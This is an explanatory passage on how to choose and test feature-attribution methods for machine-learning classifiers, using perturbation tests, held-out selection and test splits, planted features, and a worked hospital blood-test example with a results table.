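It helps to decide what question an attribution should answer before computing it. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know why their score was lower than a typical successful applicant's. The output to explain is then the score, and the input to compare against is a typical successful applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on choices like these, and that researchers should report them alongside the ranking.

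The next step is to run several attribution methods and test each one by changing the inputs. For each prediction, the evaluator replaces the top-ranked features and records how much the output changes, then does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features. A method fails this test if replacing its top-ranked features changes the output no more than replacing the random ones. Values taken from other applicants are better replacements than zeros, which may never occur in real applications. It helps to try at least two kinds of replacement. If the best method depends on which kind is used, there is no clear winner.

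This test can miss a feature that the model uses if the same information is available elsewhere. Han and Kim first replaced the ventricle only in the two video frames that the experts had outlined, and the prediction changed no more than when they replaced the control region. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the prediction changed about twice as much. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a loan model if income can be inferred from either of two columns, so they should also replace related columns together.

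The evaluator can test filtered or averaged gradients the same way as any other method. Slower methods may also be worth the extra time. In experiments by Møller and colleagues, RISE took about 200 times as long as integrated gradients on ResNet50. That might be acceptable for one appeal but not for every application.

A method that passes the test predicts how this model responds to these particular changes, but passing doesn't show that changing those features would make an applicant more likely to repay the loan.

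### Ranking the features of a dataset

When the aim is to learn which features carry information, the analyst is free to choose the classifier. The first step is to divide the data into three parts: a training part for fitting the classifiers and computing their feature rankings, a selection part for comparing those rankings, and a test part that stays untouched until the analyst has chosen a classifier. All records from the same person should go into the same part.

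The final test data are necessary because the winner of a comparison is usually chosen partly by luck, which biases its measured accuracy upward. Suppose 20 rankings each lead to a classifier with a true accuracy of 80%. With 400 selection examples, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured accuracies would be about 83.7% on average. The errors are usually correlated because all the classifiers are tested on the same examples. This correlation reduces the bias but does not remove it.

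An accuracy floor then removes classifiers that have learned too little to rank anything. The floor should be well above the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, but need not be close to the best candidate's accuracy. A strict floor would exclude many robustly trained networks, which can have the best gradients. Checking the AUROC as well guards against rejecting a classifier just because its threshold is badly placed. A floor may still reject a good ranker, as it would have with the near-chance SVM on Madelon.

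The candidates above the floor should differ in the ways that have affected rankings in experiments, such as pooling, normalisation, training method and model family. Each should be trained with several random seeds, perhaps three at first and more if the rankings differ between seeds. Averaging the importance scores over seeds reduces the effect of chance, but not any error that all the trained copies share.

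An evaluator can check for overfitting by comparing accuracy on the training and selection data. A more direct check is to hold back part of the training data, then compute the ranking once on the examples the classifier trained on and once on the held-back examples. If the two rankings differ much more than rankings from two random samples of examples would, the gradients probably depend on chance details of training. Neither check is enough to reject a candidate, since the larger of Cancela and colleagues' networks overfitted on CIFAR-100 and still gave the better single-pass ranking.

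Retraining is a more direct way to judge the rankings. The evaluator trains a separate final classifier on the top-ranked features from each candidate and measures its accuracy on the selection data. The type of final classifier, the numbers of features and the number of seeds should be the same for every ranking. A random ranking and a simple method that scores features without a classifier, such as ReliefF, are useful controls. The final classifier may favour features that suit its design, so it is safer to use one from a different family than the candidates, or to use two final classifiers.

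When a single ranking is used for the whole dataset, the test removes the same features from every example. The positions of the missing pixels therefore can't reveal an image's class, although they can when each image has its own ranking.

Redundant features can replace one another, so retraining does not identify a single correct set. It also favors suppressors, which can improve predictions even when they are unrelated to the label on their own. A biologist who wants only features that are individually related to the label needs to check that relationship separately.

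The evaluator can plant artificial features with a known relationship to the label, retrain the candidates and count how many planted features each one ranks near the top. The planted effects should include the kinds that matter for the application, because a ranker can find simple effects and miss interactions, as Reynolds and Pan's height networks did. Good results on planted features are only indirect evidence about the real ones, whose effects may be more complicated. If neither test separates two candidates, the consistency of their maps can break the tie.

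### Testing an attribution method

Researchers who propose or compare attribution methods should report results for every method on every classifier in a varied panel. For images, a reasonable panel would include convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation, a transformer and a robustly trained network, each trained with at least two seeds. The full table matters more than the average because an average can hide a reversal like the one between RISE and integrated gradients.

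The safest comparisons are between methods on the same classifier. To summarise results across the panel, a researcher can count the classifiers on which one method beats another and report the size of each gap. Averaging raw scores gives more influence to classifiers whose scores cover a wider range. To compare the classifiers themselves, the researcher needs to normalise the scores or use a measure based only on rank order.

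To be comparable, the methods also need to explain the same part of the network. Explaining it from the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does, is easier than explaining it from the pixels, as integrated gradients does. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods at the last layer, the methods located objects about equally well on the picture grids, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from explaining less of the network.

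Rao and colleagues also built a test in which attribution to some parts of the input is certainly wrong. They passed the four pictures in a grid through the network separately and gave each picture its own output, so no picture could affect another's score. Grad-CAM still highlighted a second picture of the same class, which had no influence on the output being explained. The gradient-based methods gave almost no attribution to the disconnected pictures, even when the attributions were traced back to the input pixels, where these methods did badly on ordinary grids. Passing the test rules out one kind of mistake but doesn't show that a method ranks the pixels correctly within the right picture.

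Many attribution methods have settings to tune, such as the amount of noise or blurring. Researchers should tune these on the selection data, with the same effort for every method, and report scores from the final test data. They should keep a classifier in the results table even if its results are unfavourable to the new method. They can exclude classifiers for low accuracy, but they should set that rule before seeing any attribution scores.

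Testing eight methods on six classifiers with two seeds each means evaluating 96 combinations, so slow methods like RISE may be practical only on a sample of the images. Even a large panel of classifiers covers only some of the designs in use. If one method performs best on convolutional networks and another on transformers, researchers should report that instead of naming an overall winner.

### From four candidates to one ranking

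To illustrate the procedure for ranking a dataset's features, suppose a hospital has 200 blood measurements for each of 6,000 patients, 40% of whom have a certain disease. It wants a cheaper test that uses only 20 of the measurements. The researchers use 4,000 patients for training, 1,000 for selection and 1,000 for the final test. A classifier that always answered "healthy" would be right 60% of the time, so they set the accuracy floor higher, at 75%.

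They train four candidates with three seeds each and average the importance scores over the seeds. For the candidates above the floor, they repeat the training on a copy of the data with ten planted measurements, and count how many of the ten appear in the top 30 of the 210 measurements. By chance, one or two would. Finally, for each candidate, they train a tree model on the 20 real measurements it ranked highest.

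| Candidate | Training accuracy | Selection accuracy | Planted measurements found | Tree model's accuracy with top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 99.6% | 88.4% | 5 | 80.2% |
| Small network | 89.3% | 87.0% | 8 | 83.6% |
| Large network trained with noise | 88.5% | 85.7% | 7 | 83.9% |
| Linear model | 72.4% | 71.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random ranking | – | – | – | 68.5% |

The linear model falls below the floor. Of the other three, the large network has the highest selection accuracy, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would use its ranking. Its near-perfect training accuracy is a warning sign, but the stronger evidence against it is that the tree model does more than three points worse with the network's top 20 measurements. The network also found the fewest planted measurements.

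With 1,000 selection patients, each of the tree model's accuracies has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The large network's deficit is therefore fairly convincing, but the 0.3-point gap between the other two means little, as does a difference of one planted measurement. The researchers had agreed to settle ties by training cost, so they choose the small network.

They then test the tree model with the small network's 20 measurements on the final 1,000 patients, and it gets 82.7% right. This is the figure to report, because they used the 83.6% in choosing the winner.

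The procedure takes 33 training runs: 12 for the candidates, 9 for the copies with planted measurements, and 12 for the tree models, including the random control. Also trying sets of 10 and 40 measurements would add 24 runs.

The result doesn't show that the 20 measurements cause the disease, or that no other 20 would do as well. It also doesn't apply to explaining a diagnosis. If the hospital already used the large network and a patient asked about their diagnosis, the researchers would have to explain that network, even though its gradients were the worst guide to choosing measurements for the cheaper test.
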